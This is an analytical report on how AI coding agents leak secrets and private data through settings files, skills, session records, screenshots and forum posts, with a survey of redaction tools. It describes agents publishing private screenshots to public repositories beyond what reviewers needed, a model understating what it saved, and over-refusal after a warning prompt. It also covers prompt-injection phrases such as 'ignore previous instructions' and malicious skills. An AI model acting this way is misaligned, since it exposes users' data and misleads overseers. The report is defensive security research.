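In the first three days of November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for current and earlier copies of the personal settings file, for the similar file that teams share on purpose, and for saved conversations with agents.

| Where Apiiro looked | Copies found | Copies with a secret | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal settings files, current version | 104,185 | 1,122 | 1,379 |
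| Earlier versions of those files | – | – | 734 more, in 509 repositories |
| Shared settings files, saved conversations and other places | 76,011 shared settings files | 298 shared settings files | About 426 more |
| Total | | | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

The 426 is what remains after subtracting the other counts from the total.

Press reports gave different numbers for the same research, mostly because they counted different things. The Hacker News put 1,122 in its headline, which is the number of current files with at least one secret. Cornelißen led with 2,539, the total number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the personal settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to 2,282. It seems to give the number of files as the number of secrets, since replacing 1,122 with 1,379 brings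 the sum to 2,539.

Apiiro did not test whether any of the 2,539 secrets worked, since logging in to a stranger's database would itself be an intrusion, but one company confirmed that its key was live after Apiiro warned it. Apiiro counted a value if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer had to agree. A Japanese report, IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), gives the split for the current files as 636 by format and 743 by server address. IT Post also notes that Apiiro sells security products.

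Only about 1.1% of the current files contained a secret, but some secrets were powerful. They included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. One secret was the owner's password for a medical-records database, and another was a database vendor's administrator key for its own cloud. Half of the repositories had exposed their secrets for at least 217 days.

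Secrets build up in an agent's settings files as people use it. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. This may help to explain why an earlier search by Lakera, an AI security company, found a much higher overall rate. Lakera investigated after Kirill Efimov noticed these files inside packages published on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera checked about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, of which 33, or roughly one in 13, contained live credentials. Published packages have probably had more work done on them than the average GitHub project, so their settings files have had longer to fill up. Lakera's rate is also rather uncertain because it is based on only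 33 cases.

### How the settings file gets published

Claude Code tries to prevent this. When it first creates the settings file inside a repository, it adds the file's name to a list on the developer's computer. Git, the program that tracks versions, leaves files on that list out of commits. The list applies only to that user on that computer, so it doesn't help if someone continues the project on another machine. It also doesn't help if the folder becomes a repository after the file is created. If the file is already in the repository, Git keeps tracking it despite the list, and every newly approved command goes into the next commit that includes the file.

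Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes an online reply to the findings from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He argued that people must have created and committed these files by hand, because Claude Code keeps the file out of Git when it creates one. Apiiro's data make that unlikely as a general explanation. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, at least one commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author. In about half the cases, then, the agent took part in a commit it could have questioned, though it may not have chosen to include the file, since a developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn against including files such as `.env` but don't mention its own settings file.

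Cherny also said that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saves, and that Anthropic was looking into preventing the problem, including with a basic scan for secrets. He recommended that developers use the scanners that GitHub and others offer, although two widely used scanners between them missed 215 of the 1,122 files. He also advised switching to auto mode, which eliminates hand-kept lists of approved commands. A reader pointed out that auto mode still asks about some sensitive commands and could save them in the same way, and Cherny replied "good catch". A user had reported the problem in August 2025, but an automated program closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Anthropic did not answer that report or any of the three later ones.

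Deleting the file leaves the secret in the version history and possibly in other people's copies of the repository, known as *forks*. Apiiro found the same secrets in 211 forks of 74 repositories. It therefore advises replacing every credential the file has ever contained, then cleaning up.

### Skills that print their keys

A *skill* is an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as sending invoices through an accounting service. It usually consists of a page of instructions for the model and some scripts for the agent to run. Many agents run these scripts directly on the user's computer, where the scripts can read anything the agent can, including stored credentials.

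*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. It counted a leak whenever a credential reached a person or channel that the skill's stated purpose neither mentioned nor required. A skill that openly sends your key to an accounting service would not count as a leak unless it also did something like write the key to a log.

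The researchers first ran a keyword search on the 17,022 skills for terms such as "token" and for the opening characters of common keys, which left 8,679. Programs then searched the written instructions for credential terms near verbs such as "send" or "store", and for language typical of prompt injection or attempts to trick people. They also checked whether the code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156 skills, which the researchers ran in isolated test environments with fake credentials while monitoring the network traffic. They flagged 1,427. Three reviewers then compared what each skill did with what its developer seemed to intend, and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

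Of the 520 skills, 83 were malicious, built to steal credentials or take control of the agent. The other 437 contained careless mistakes, most commonly leftover debugging code. A programmer may add a line like `print("Using key:", api_key)` to check that a script has loaded its key. When the programmer runs the script by hand, the key appears on their own screen and disappears when the window closes. But when an agent runs it, the host captures everything the script prints and adds it to the context window as tool output. The key then spreads as the ferry company's password did, and anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get it by asking.

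Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 of 1,371 issues, or 73.5%, to printed credentials of this kind. They count 1,708 issues in total, so the 1,371 are apparently those in careless skills. Printed credentials would make up at least about 59% of all the issues. The script could have fetched and used the key without the model seeing it, but one forgotten line that prints the key exposes it.

Chen and colleagues found 76.3% of these leaks only by considering the code and the instructions together, so a reviewer who checks just one will miss most of them. In the tests, attackers could exploit credentials from 466 of the 520 skills, nearly always during routine use and without special privileges. These results come from fake credentials in a test environment, so they show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has done it. The sample also weights every skill equally, regardless of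 how many people use it.

In 107 of the skills, the developer had written a real credential into the skill, and 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development. Chen and colleagues conclude that code-writing tools spread insecure patterns. This may be right, but we can't tell from the 72% without knowing the share among skills that don't leak. If most people now write skills with an AI assistant, most leaking skills will show signs of one even if the assistants don't make leaks more likely. After the researchers reported the problems, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code. Some of the removed credentials remain in more than 50 forks.

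### The break-in at Cursor

The leaks described so far involve files that a developer published, usually by accident. A company can also lose credentials from session records that it never meant to publish. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, posted on 13 November 2026, describes how this happened.

Cursor stored records of users' sessions with its coding agent. It was allowed to train models on sessions from users who hadn't turned on a setting called Privacy Mode. It put a limited number of these records, mostly from 2025, in online storage shared with Fireworks, an outside company that provided training and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks had an access key that let it read the files but not change them.

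Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it and copied the records. A small number of the records contained credentials that Cursor says "had not been redacted", which suggests that someone had tried to remove credentials and missed some. The attacker used these credentials to get into several online services that Cursor's staff relied on. Cursor doesn't explain how credentials for its own services got into the records. One possibility is that its engineers use their own product.

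Those services held more information for the attacker to take, including archived source code, emails with customers, usage data and summaries of some conversations with agents. They also held more credentials, which some users had sent to the support team. Cursor's monitoring systems detected the intrusion, and the company deactivated Fireworks' key and began replacing the exposed credentials.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential, this time from data in Cursor's internal systems, to tamper with Cursor's extension marketplace, where developers install additions to the editor. One of these is an Anthropic extension that runs Claude Code. The attacker put malicious copies of it in the marketplace's *cache*, the stored copies that the marketplace sends to users who download an extension. The original in Open VSX, the public registry behind the marketplace, was never affected,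 and Anthropic's product was not at fault. The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, which is an upper limit on how many received the malicious copies. Cursor does not say how many computers the attacker got into.

Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt. By then it had taken the marketplace offline, checked every other extension and warned its customers. It also stopped using Fireworks, replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, and extended its scanning for secrets to more of its stored data.

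The original leak was small by the usual measures. Cursor says that the attacker got session records from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. But an attacker needs only one useful credential, and in this case each system contained a way to get into another. Fireworks' read-only key prevented the attacker from altering the records, but the attacker could still read them and use some of what they contained to access other systems.

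The records' age gave little protection either. Most were from 2025, and at least some of the credentials in them still worked in autumn 2026, as GitGuardian's retest would suggest. If the records had been a year old and Cursor had replaced its credentials within the past month, many of the credentials the attacker copied would no longer have worked.

### Sessions on developers' own machines

Malicious software can collect the session records that agents save on developers' computers. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in late 2025 that spread through shared code packages and stole credentials from the machines it infected. On 6,943 machines, it found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. More than half of the machines were automated servers for building and testing software, not personal computers. GitGuardian counted copies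 of every kind, so its figures don't show how many were in agents' records. They do show that ordinary work can leave many copies of a secret, and agents' records can add more.

Developers also publish sessions deliberately, for instance to show colleagues how they solved a problem or to report a bug. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data from 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks in public repositories (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026).

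### Which leaks come from showing the work?

A key in published code or an MCP file would leak even if the agent explained nothing and nobody stored its sessions, because the developer put it there for the program to use. GitGuardian's 28.65 million secrets are of this kind, as are the real credentials written into skills. Agents may well make such leaks more frequent by producing more code, but the cause is ordinary carelessness with credentials, which shorter reasoning traces or vaguer progress notes would not prevent.

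The saved approvals are harder to classify. Claude Code has to be transparent with the developer and show the full command, because nobody can sensibly approve a command without seeing it. The leak happens when the program then stores the command in a settings file so that the developer doesn't have to approve it again. That file exists for convenience and no overseer reads it, so Anthropic could remove passwords from it without making the agent harder to check.

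Printed keys leak through a human habit of transparency. The programmer printed the key to see what the script was doing, which was reasonable until an agent's host began copying the output into a model's context. Printing "key loaded" instead would be just as informative.

Credentials in hidden reasoning are much closer to the problem described earlier, in which a model copies a value into its trace while it works. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports a similar leak, in which coding agents published internal screenshots when developers asked them to show reviewers their changes. In both cases, the agent included the secret in an explanation or demonstration of its work.

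The Cursor incident was possible because Cursor kept session records, which can contain a password even if the model never repeats it. Cursor kept these records to train models, but a company that kept them for monitoring would face the same risk. It could reduce this risk by redacting the records, restricting who can read them, or using a credential broker (a service that logs in on the agent's behalf) so that the password never enters the session.

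Leaks through agents' explanations and records are harder to count than leaks in published code, so the totals of 182 credentials from hidden reasoning and millions from published code are not a fair comparison. GitGuardian can search all of public GitHub, but the great majority of session records are on private machines and company servers that no outside researcher can examine. Cursor's customers learned what was in their session records only after someone had stolen the records.

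## When does reporting progress become the leak?

An agent's report to colleagues can leak without any theft if the agent puts it somewhere that other people can read, whereas the attacker in the Cursor incident needed a stolen key to reach the session records. In September 2026 the security company Glow published an investigation of such leaks, which it named PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents for screenshots of finished work, and more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations had ended up on public GitHub pages. Researchers have found related failures in agents that write notes, send workplace messages or post on a forum.

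### Screenshots for reviewers

Each case Glow investigated began with a developer's ordinary request for an agent to change how a page looked and provide before-and-after pictures so that reviewers could judge the result. A person can add a picture to a pull request by dragging it into the browser, but agents usually work through `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which could write only text until September 2026. Developers had been asking GitHub to change that since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

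Pictures saved in the project's own private repository showed up as broken images in the pull request. So the agents put the pictures in a separate public repository, often one they had just created, and linked to them in the pull request. Reviewers could then see the before-and-after pictures, but so could anyone else who came across the repository.

Glow found the images in more than 900 repositories. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's own username, which helps explain why companies missed the leak. Security teams normally check the repositories their company owns, and their scanners search text for secrets, not pictures. Some images were even harder to find because the agent had attached them to a *release*, a packaged version of a project, so they didn't appear in the list of files.

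In one leak, a developer at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees wanted an agent to confirm that a repair to an internal billing screen had worked. The agent created a public repository under the developer's username and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still there when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Reviewers could have judged the fix just as well from screenshots with invented customer data.

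About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source tool that uploads screenshots for code reviews. One was a financial services firm, whose images showed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two screen recordings showed the controls for moving money. At several large organisations the agent had found gitshot by itself. Elsewhere a developer may have chosen it, and Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, notes that the tool's documentation includes a warning that the repository is public. A person's decision may therefore have contributed as much as the agent's to some of these leaks.

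Glow, which sells software that controls what agents can do, hasn't published how it found or counted the images, or said whether any outsider downloaded them. Heaton summarises a separate check by The Hacker News, which counted roughly 130 public repositories that gitshot had made. The Hacker News also looked at the tool's code and saw that its uploads are public by default. These findings fit Glow's count of over 100 accounts that leaked through gitshot and leave little doubt about how those leaks happen, but Glow is still the only source for the total of 13,000.

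### The agent's explanation

Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory, using Claude Code with Opus 5. The researchers asked the agent to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and to show the result. The agent created a new public repository, `sweeper-demo/pr-assets`, and put two screenshots in it.

In its recorded reasoning, the agent wrote that GitHub fetches the images in a pull request description without logging in, so a picture from a private repository "shows up broken for reviewers". The agent was also supposed to leave nothing in the project except `index.html`. The only way to meet both requirements was "to host the PNGs elsewhere", it wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

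There were other ways to share the images. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on for `gh`, stores images in a part of the private repository that the list of branches doesn't show, and its links work only for reviewers whose browsers are logged in with access to the project. Sheldon (2026), in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments*, found that GitHub's own upload service accepted images from the command line through an undocumented address, but wasn't sure that GitHub had meant to allow it. An agent might not know about either method, but it could have left the two files on the developer's laptop and asked the developer to drag them into the browser, which takes less than a minute.

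The agent named two requirements and met both, but it did not consider a third, that only the reviewers should see the pictures. The developer hadn't stated this one, presumably because no colleague would have needed to be told. The agent's reasoning begins by noting that the repository is private, which was the information it needed, but it treated that fact only as the technical reason images wouldn't load.

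Heaton argues that the agent broke no rule, since it had been told to show reviewers the result and was allowed to create repositories. It broke no written rule, but whoever made the repository private had already decided who should see the work. A contractor who posted a client's screens on a public website could hardly excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

In terms of contextual privacy, the sender, the subject and the information were all appropriate, and the only problem was who could receive it. A report's *intended audience* is the people the agent has in mind when it writes, and its *actual audience* is everyone who can open the place where the report ends up. A reviewer can't easily notice when the two differ, because a picture looks the same in the pull request whether it is stored privately or publicly.

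### Plain reasoning, and nobody stopped it

The laboratory agent fully disclosed, in plain English, what it had done and why, as advocates of readable reasoning hope agents will. This did not help prevent the leak, partly because the disclosure came too late. The agent wrote "I created", so the repository already existed by the time anyone could read about it. A quick reader could have deleted the repository but could not have stopped the images from being uploaded.

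Glow says this reasoning is representative of the agents at many of the affected organisations but doesn't explain how it knows what those agents wrote. The agents ran on several AI models, which Glow hasn't named, so some may have explained the step less clearly or not at all. Still, each pull request linked to images in a public repository, and reviewers seem to have looked at the images without checking where they came from.

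An automated monitor might have missed it too. Monitors mostly look for misconduct, but this agent was only trying to get two images to display, and its reasoning contains no hint of bad intent. To catch the leak, a monitor would need to check, before the command runs, who can read the location the agent is writing to.

That check doesn't require the agent's reasoning, because the command that creates a repository also determines whether it is public. Heaton recommends that a person approve any action that makes something public, including creating a public repository, pushing files to a personal account, publishing a *gist* (a page for sharing snippets) and switching a private repository to public. Heaton wants this requirement in the agent's permission settings, not "in a polite request in the prompt". *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*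 (Markovic, 2026) reports Glow's own broader advice, which is that most agents "can be configured not to work unattended" and that the security team should be in charge of that configuration.

Heaton's rule seems better for this problem. Developers who have to approve every step will soon approve steps without reading them, or save a rule that stops the questions. They have a reason to read the questions if the agent asks only when the audience is about to grow. The rule also reduces oversight very little, since reviewers still get their screenshots and the session record stays complete.

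### How one workaround spread

The most complete leak Glow found was at a software vendor. In early July, several engineers' agents began posting their review screenshots on public pages, and within a week over a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill for every development ticket. They went on to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product, along with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

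Saving a method that worked is normally good practice because, like the progress notes agents keep on long tasks, it saves the next session from having to solve the problem again. Here it turned one bad decision into a standing instruction. An agent that loads such a skill no longer meets the obstacle or reasons about it, so later traces may show only a routine step. The skill file is the best place for a person to catch the mistake, and Heaton advises teams to read the instruction files their agents load.

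GitHub has since removed the original obstacle. On 1 September 2026, eight days before Glow began to warn the affected organisations, GitHub (2026) added an `--attach` option to version 2.99.0 of `gh`. It uploads an image or video to a pull request, an issue (a bug report or task) or a comment. GitHub presented the option as a convenience and didn't mention leaks, but noted that coding agents can use it to "show a result rather than describe it". In late October, GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) introduced a way to attach agents' plans, research and web pages to an issue. Both features keep an agent's report beside the work it describes, so a report on a private project should be visible mostly to people who can already see the project.

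The fix doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. It also requires write access to the repository, and GitHub lists only two kinds of login token that it accepts. Fine-grained tokens, which a careful team might use to limit an agent to a few repositories, are not listed, so an agent using one may still be unable to attach an image. Updating `gh` also doesn't change skills that teams have already saved. An agent instructed to publish its screenshots will presumably keep doing so until somebody edits the skill file.

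### Text copied out of pictures

The agents in PixelLeak published whole images. An agent that can read an image may also copy sensitive text from it into something it writes, where the text is easier to search and pass on. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with four commercial models in April 2026. It used synthetic screenshots of chats, forms, documents, dashboards and app screens. In the agent test, fifty of the screenshots each contained an invented item of private data or a credential. One task let the model save a note with useful details from the screenshot for later automation, and the other let it email the content that needed action to a fixed operations inbox. The tools were simulated, so no data was sent anywhere.

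The models copied the sensitive item into the note or email in 309 of 392 valid runs, or 78.8%.

| Model | Copied into a saved note | Copied into an email |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90% | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 | 72% | 74% |

Only Claude was much more careful with an email to other people than with a note. For GPT-5.4 and Grok, the destination made almost no difference. The researchers also gave the models a web search tool, and the rate dropped to 1% for searches. Wang and colleagues suggest that search queries are short and a phone number is of little use in them, whereas models writing a note or a handover are encouraged to preserve everything. If they are right, the models left the data out of their searches because it was useless there, not because it was private.

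Someone reading only the models' replies would have missed almost all of this. In 78.1% of runs, the item appeared in the tool call but not in the reply. In one example, the model replied "I saved the visible onboarding details", but the saved note included an employee's credit card number.

The rates measure copying, which isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues count any copy of a labelled item as a failure, but someone who asks for a note about a screenshot may well want the email address in it. Email addresses had the highest rate, at 97%. Copying passwords is harder to excuse, and the models copied 71% of them. The rate for API keys was 36%, perhaps because the models recognise keys as secrets. It may also be lower because the test counts only exact copies, and a long random string is easy to get slightly wrong.

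Wang and colleagues then added a warning to the models' instructions, telling them not to transcribe personal data and to refuse when in doubt. Copying fell to 2%, but mainly because the models didn't save or send anything in 94% of runs. The share of runs that produced a report free of the sensitive item also fell, from 17% without the warning to 4% with it. An overseer who relied on those notes would have lost nearly all of them. A less absolute warning might do better, since this one practically invited refusal, but the researchers tried only one.

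### Thorough answers to the wrong people

A report can go to the person the user named and still tell that person too much. Wenjie Fu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and colleagues built a test for this problem called CI-Work, described in LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026). In its 125 simulated office tasks, an agent writes to a boss, staff, a peer, another team or someone outside the company. The agent has to find what it needs in sources such as chat threads, meeting transcripts and emails, which also contain related material that would be inappropriate to share.

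In one task, the agent negotiated the renewal of a software contract. It correctly gave the vendor the company's current usage and some benchmarks from competitors, but it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would soon require more licences. A search for documents relevant to the renewal would turn up all of this material. To decide what to share, the agent needed to understand that the vendor was the opposing party in the negotiation.

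Leading models violated contextual privacy at rates between 16% and 51%, and higher task completion often went with more violations. This may be because an agent that gathers and writes more includes more of everything, including information it should withhold. But that doesn't explain why violations nearly doubled from the baseline when users pointed the agent to the relevant documents, even though the agent passed on less of the essential information. The agent may have treated the user's pointer as permission to share whatever the documents contained. Asking the agent to be "thorough" also raised the rate of violations, which complicates oversight because people who want a full account of an agent's work naturally ask it to be thorough.

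Fu concludes, "We cannot just trust the model itself," and wants companies to filter information by the recipient's role before it reaches the model. This would prevent the worst disclosures, since an agent that has never read about the acquisition can't mention it. It would also make the agent a weaker negotiator in some cases, because knowing the contingency budget helps a negotiator decide when to accept an offer. Good human negotiators routinely use such information without revealing it.

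### Keys on a forum for agents

The examples so far involve reports to a few chosen readers, but agents on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, write for anyone who visits. Only AI agents can post there, and people take part by directing an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public archive of the site's first nine days, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents. A search for strings that look like API keys found 572 matches from 101 agents, including at least one in the format of Anthropic's keys.

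Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the matches were working keys, and a pattern search also picks up made-up examples and cancelled keys. Repetition could have inflated the count as well, because about half of all comments on the site were exact duplicates. The 101 agents that posted matches during those nine days were only 0.4% of those on the site, but many of the others may never have had access to a key.

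References to *system prompts*, the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent, were far more common; the search found 6,128 from 2,119 agents. That count includes mentions of SOUL.md, a configuration file, even though a mention may reveal nothing about the file's contents. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the 25,376 possible security problems of all kinds, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a few operators were running automated tools to collect such information.

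The archive can't show why a particular agent posted a key. Its operator may have told it to, or it may have been describing its setup to other agents, as a programmer does when asking for help on a forum. Another agent may have tricked it, since the researchers found 5,105 matches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Elsewhere, attackers have used prompt injection to make agents that review code post credentials in their comments. Whatever the reason, an owner whose agent posted a working key has to replace the key, because deleting the post from Moltbook doesn't remove it from the archive, which anyone can download.

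## How well does redaction remove secrets from an agent's records?

Nobody can recall a key once it is in a public archive, so the obvious remedy is to remove it before the record leaves the company. *Redaction* means removing or masking secrets in a record. A program usually does this, because few people have time to read every session. Programs are good at redacting credentials with a distinctive format, and even better with those whose exact value they already have. They do much worse with short passwords, screenshots and private facts in ordinary prose. Most also mask some harmless text that an overseer may need.

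An agent's records can contain many apparent credentials. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched all of one coding agent's sessions on Khan's workstation from April to October 2026. The 45 sessions contained 102,233 entries, of which 1,326, in 16 sessions, included something that looked like a credential. Only 44 of these were the human's prompts. The rest were the agent's messages (654) and the commands and other arguments it gave its tools (628). The search matched specific token formats 208 times but found only five different tokens. One developer's sessions may not be typical, but these fit the pattern described earlier, in which a few secrets are copied many times.

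### Matching known key formats

Many companies issue keys with a fixed format. Access keys for Amazon's cloud begin with `AKIA`, and one kind of GitHub token begins with `ghp_`. A scanner checks the text against a list of *regular expressions*, which are patterns such as "AKIA, then 16 capital letters or digits". The redactor replaces each match with a label such as `[AWS_KEY]`. The method is fast, and when it makes a mistake, anyone can read the pattern and see why.

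It is also hard to write a pattern that recognizes where a key ends. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated fake keys and placed them in different surroundings. Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, found an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed it in `f(AKIA...)`. The version Mishra tested missed six of the nine key types it could detect when a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand came next, because its rules allow only a few specific characters to follow a key. Web addresses use ampersands to separate values, so Gitleaks would miss one of these keys in the middle of a link.

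Agents' records may well cause the same trouble. Many hosts store sessions in JSON, a text format that puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a piece of text. A key in quotation marks would be followed by a backslash, which isn't on Gitleaks' list either. Mishra didn't test this case.

Mishra's own scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, which is about one in 64 of them. A third scanner, TruffleHog, could detect keys whatever the text around them, but it recognised only six of the ten key types when each key appeared alone.

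A larger gap is that many secrets have no fixed shape. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that redacts its files before sealing them. Its documentation lists what the scanner misses: passwords, database connection strings, some private keys and login tokens, several cloud companies' keys, and personal data in general. The recorder scans the redacted files again as a check, but a second scan with the same rules would miss the same things, including the ferry company's password, `tide#Lantern7`.

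### Measuring randomness

Scanners try to find secrets without a known format by looking for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. A string of identical characters scores 0 bits per character. The six characters in the password `mcjrx4` are all different, so p is 1/6 for each and H = log₂ 6, or about 2.58. Gitleaks treats a string without a known format as a possible secret if it scores at least 3.5.

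A 40-character hexadecimal key uses only 16 symbols (0 to 9 and a to f), so it can't score above log₂ 16 = 4, and a random one typically scores about 3.7. Git commonly identifies each commit by a 40-character hexadecimal hash, which also scores about 3.7. The score depends only on how often each character appears, so it can't distinguish a payment system's key from a harmless commit hash. Coding agents' records are full of these hashes, and a reviewer needs them to see which version of the code the agent changed.

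Short passwords have the opposite problem. A string can't score more than log₂ of its length, so a password under 12 characters can't reach 3.5, however random it is. `tide#Lantern7` scores 3.24, and so does the word "configuration", because both have 13 characters, three of which occur twice. Any cut-off low enough to catch the password would flag the word too.

*Rare Not Random*, by lookingatcomputer, the creator of Gitleaks, suggests measuring how unlike ordinary text a string is, instead of measuring its entropy. Language models split text into tokens. Common words become one or two long tokens, while a random string breaks into many short ones, so most secrets have few characters per token. On CredData, a public collection of real code with labelled secrets and lookalikes, this measure detected 98.6% of the secrets, compared with 70.4% for entropy. About 57% of the strings it selected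 were real secrets, compared with 21% for entropy.

These figures come from classifying strings already extracted from code, so they don't show how well the measure works on a whole file. The author also maintains Betterleaks, a new scanner that uses the measure. The measure misses weak passwords such as `password123` because they consist of ordinary words, and it probably still flags commit hashes because they break into short tokens, as secrets do.

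### Masking exact values

A company that keeps its credentials in a *secret store*, a protected database, can give the redaction program the exact values to look for. The program searches each new piece of text for those values and replaces any it finds with a label. This removes a password like `tide#Lantern7` without removing ordinary words like "configuration". False alarms are rare unless someone has chosen a common word, such as `admin`, as a password.

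GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, masks secrets in its logs in this way. Powell (2022) found while using it that when a job adds a value to the list, the service masks that value only in what the job writes afterwards. The text also has to match exactly. Datadog warns that if a function changes the form of a stored secret, GitHub's redaction can't recognise the resulting string. GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against storing structured data as a secret, so that redaction works correctly.

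In a web address, the `#` in the ferry company's password becomes `%23`. In Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text, the whole password becomes `dGlkZSNMYW50ZXJuNw==`. The redactor can add such variants to its list, but it can't foresee every fragment. The agent wrote in its trace that the site might be sending only `tide`, so a redactor that masked the full password would still leave the password's first four characters beside the label.

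Exact masking also covers only the secrets a company has put in the store, so it misses a password that a customer pasted into a support request. The redactor can read every credential in the store, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

### Training a classifier

Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, and a company can't list them all beforehand, but a classifier can learn to recognise them from labelled examples. OpenAI (2026) describes one called Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It uses the text on both sides of each token to estimate how likely the token is to begin, continue or end an item in one of eight categories, including names, addresses, phone numbers and secrets. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the filter masks a full name instead of half of it.

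On CredData, Privacy Filter marked 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to secrets, and 74.7% of the tokens it marked as secret were correct. On invented sentences, it marked 71% of the secret tokens when a clue such as "my password is" came before the secret, 42% when the clue came afterwards, and 36% when there was no clue. Code is full of clues such as `password =`, which probably explains the better result on CredData. An agent's reasoning often has fewer clues, as in "It works with tide#Lantern7, so the server is fine."

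OpenAI also found that unusual spacing lowered detection, and that the filter often failed when the clue to a secret was far from the secret itself. For example, a user might agree to call an account number "marigold" and give the number much later. This could happen many times in a long agent session.

Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, use a related approach to detect only credentials. They use an older language model to turn each string into a list of numbers, then train a classifier on those lists. Their definition of a password includes short secrets with an entropy below 3.5, so they target secrets that an entropy filter misses.

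### Asking a language model

The last method is to ask a language model whether the text contains private data, and where. A capable model can use the meaning of a sentence, so it has some chance of detecting that the sentence about the oncology clinic reveals an illness. This method is slower and more expensive than the others, and if an outside company runs the model, that company receives every secret in the text.

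*Safer Reasoning Traces*, a study from the Technical University of Munich published in March 2026, compared several of these methods. The researchers used 11 types of invented personal data and weighted each by how much harm a leak could do:

| Type of data | Weight |
|---|---|
| Name, sex, job title, company | 1 |
| Date of birth, phone number, email address, IP address, MAC address (which identifies a device) | 3 |
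| Credit card number, social security number | 9 |

They first measured how often six models leaked these details. Each prompt gave the model a detail as part of a fictional study and then asked for it, either outright or with an instruction to think step by step. The models didn't need to reason to find the answer. Over 100 trials for each model and type of data, the detail appeared in 52.3% of the plain responses and 86.3% of the step-by-step ones. Llama 3.3 repeated email addresses in 1% of plain responses and all step-by-step ones. Claude Opus didn't repeat a credit card number in either condition.

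Some of this increase may come from the wording. The step-by-step prompt also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a final answer, which is a firmer request for the detail. In a separate test, the researchers limited five models' reasoning length. The overall leak rate was 38.9% without reasoning, 57.3% with up to 138 tokens and 67.3% with up to 1,035. The rise beyond 138 tokens came entirely from OpenAI's o3, apparently because the shorter limits cut off its responses. The other models leaked about as much with short reasoning as with long.

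The researchers then tested five filters on the models' output. *Recall* is the share of leaks that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are leaks. F1 combines the two into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where 1 is the best possible. The researchers calculated F1 for each type of data and averaged the results using the weights above.

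| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 | Share of output text that is still sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 41% | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Classifier based on word frequency | 32% | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2, a model that recognises names and identifiers | 56% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.2% |

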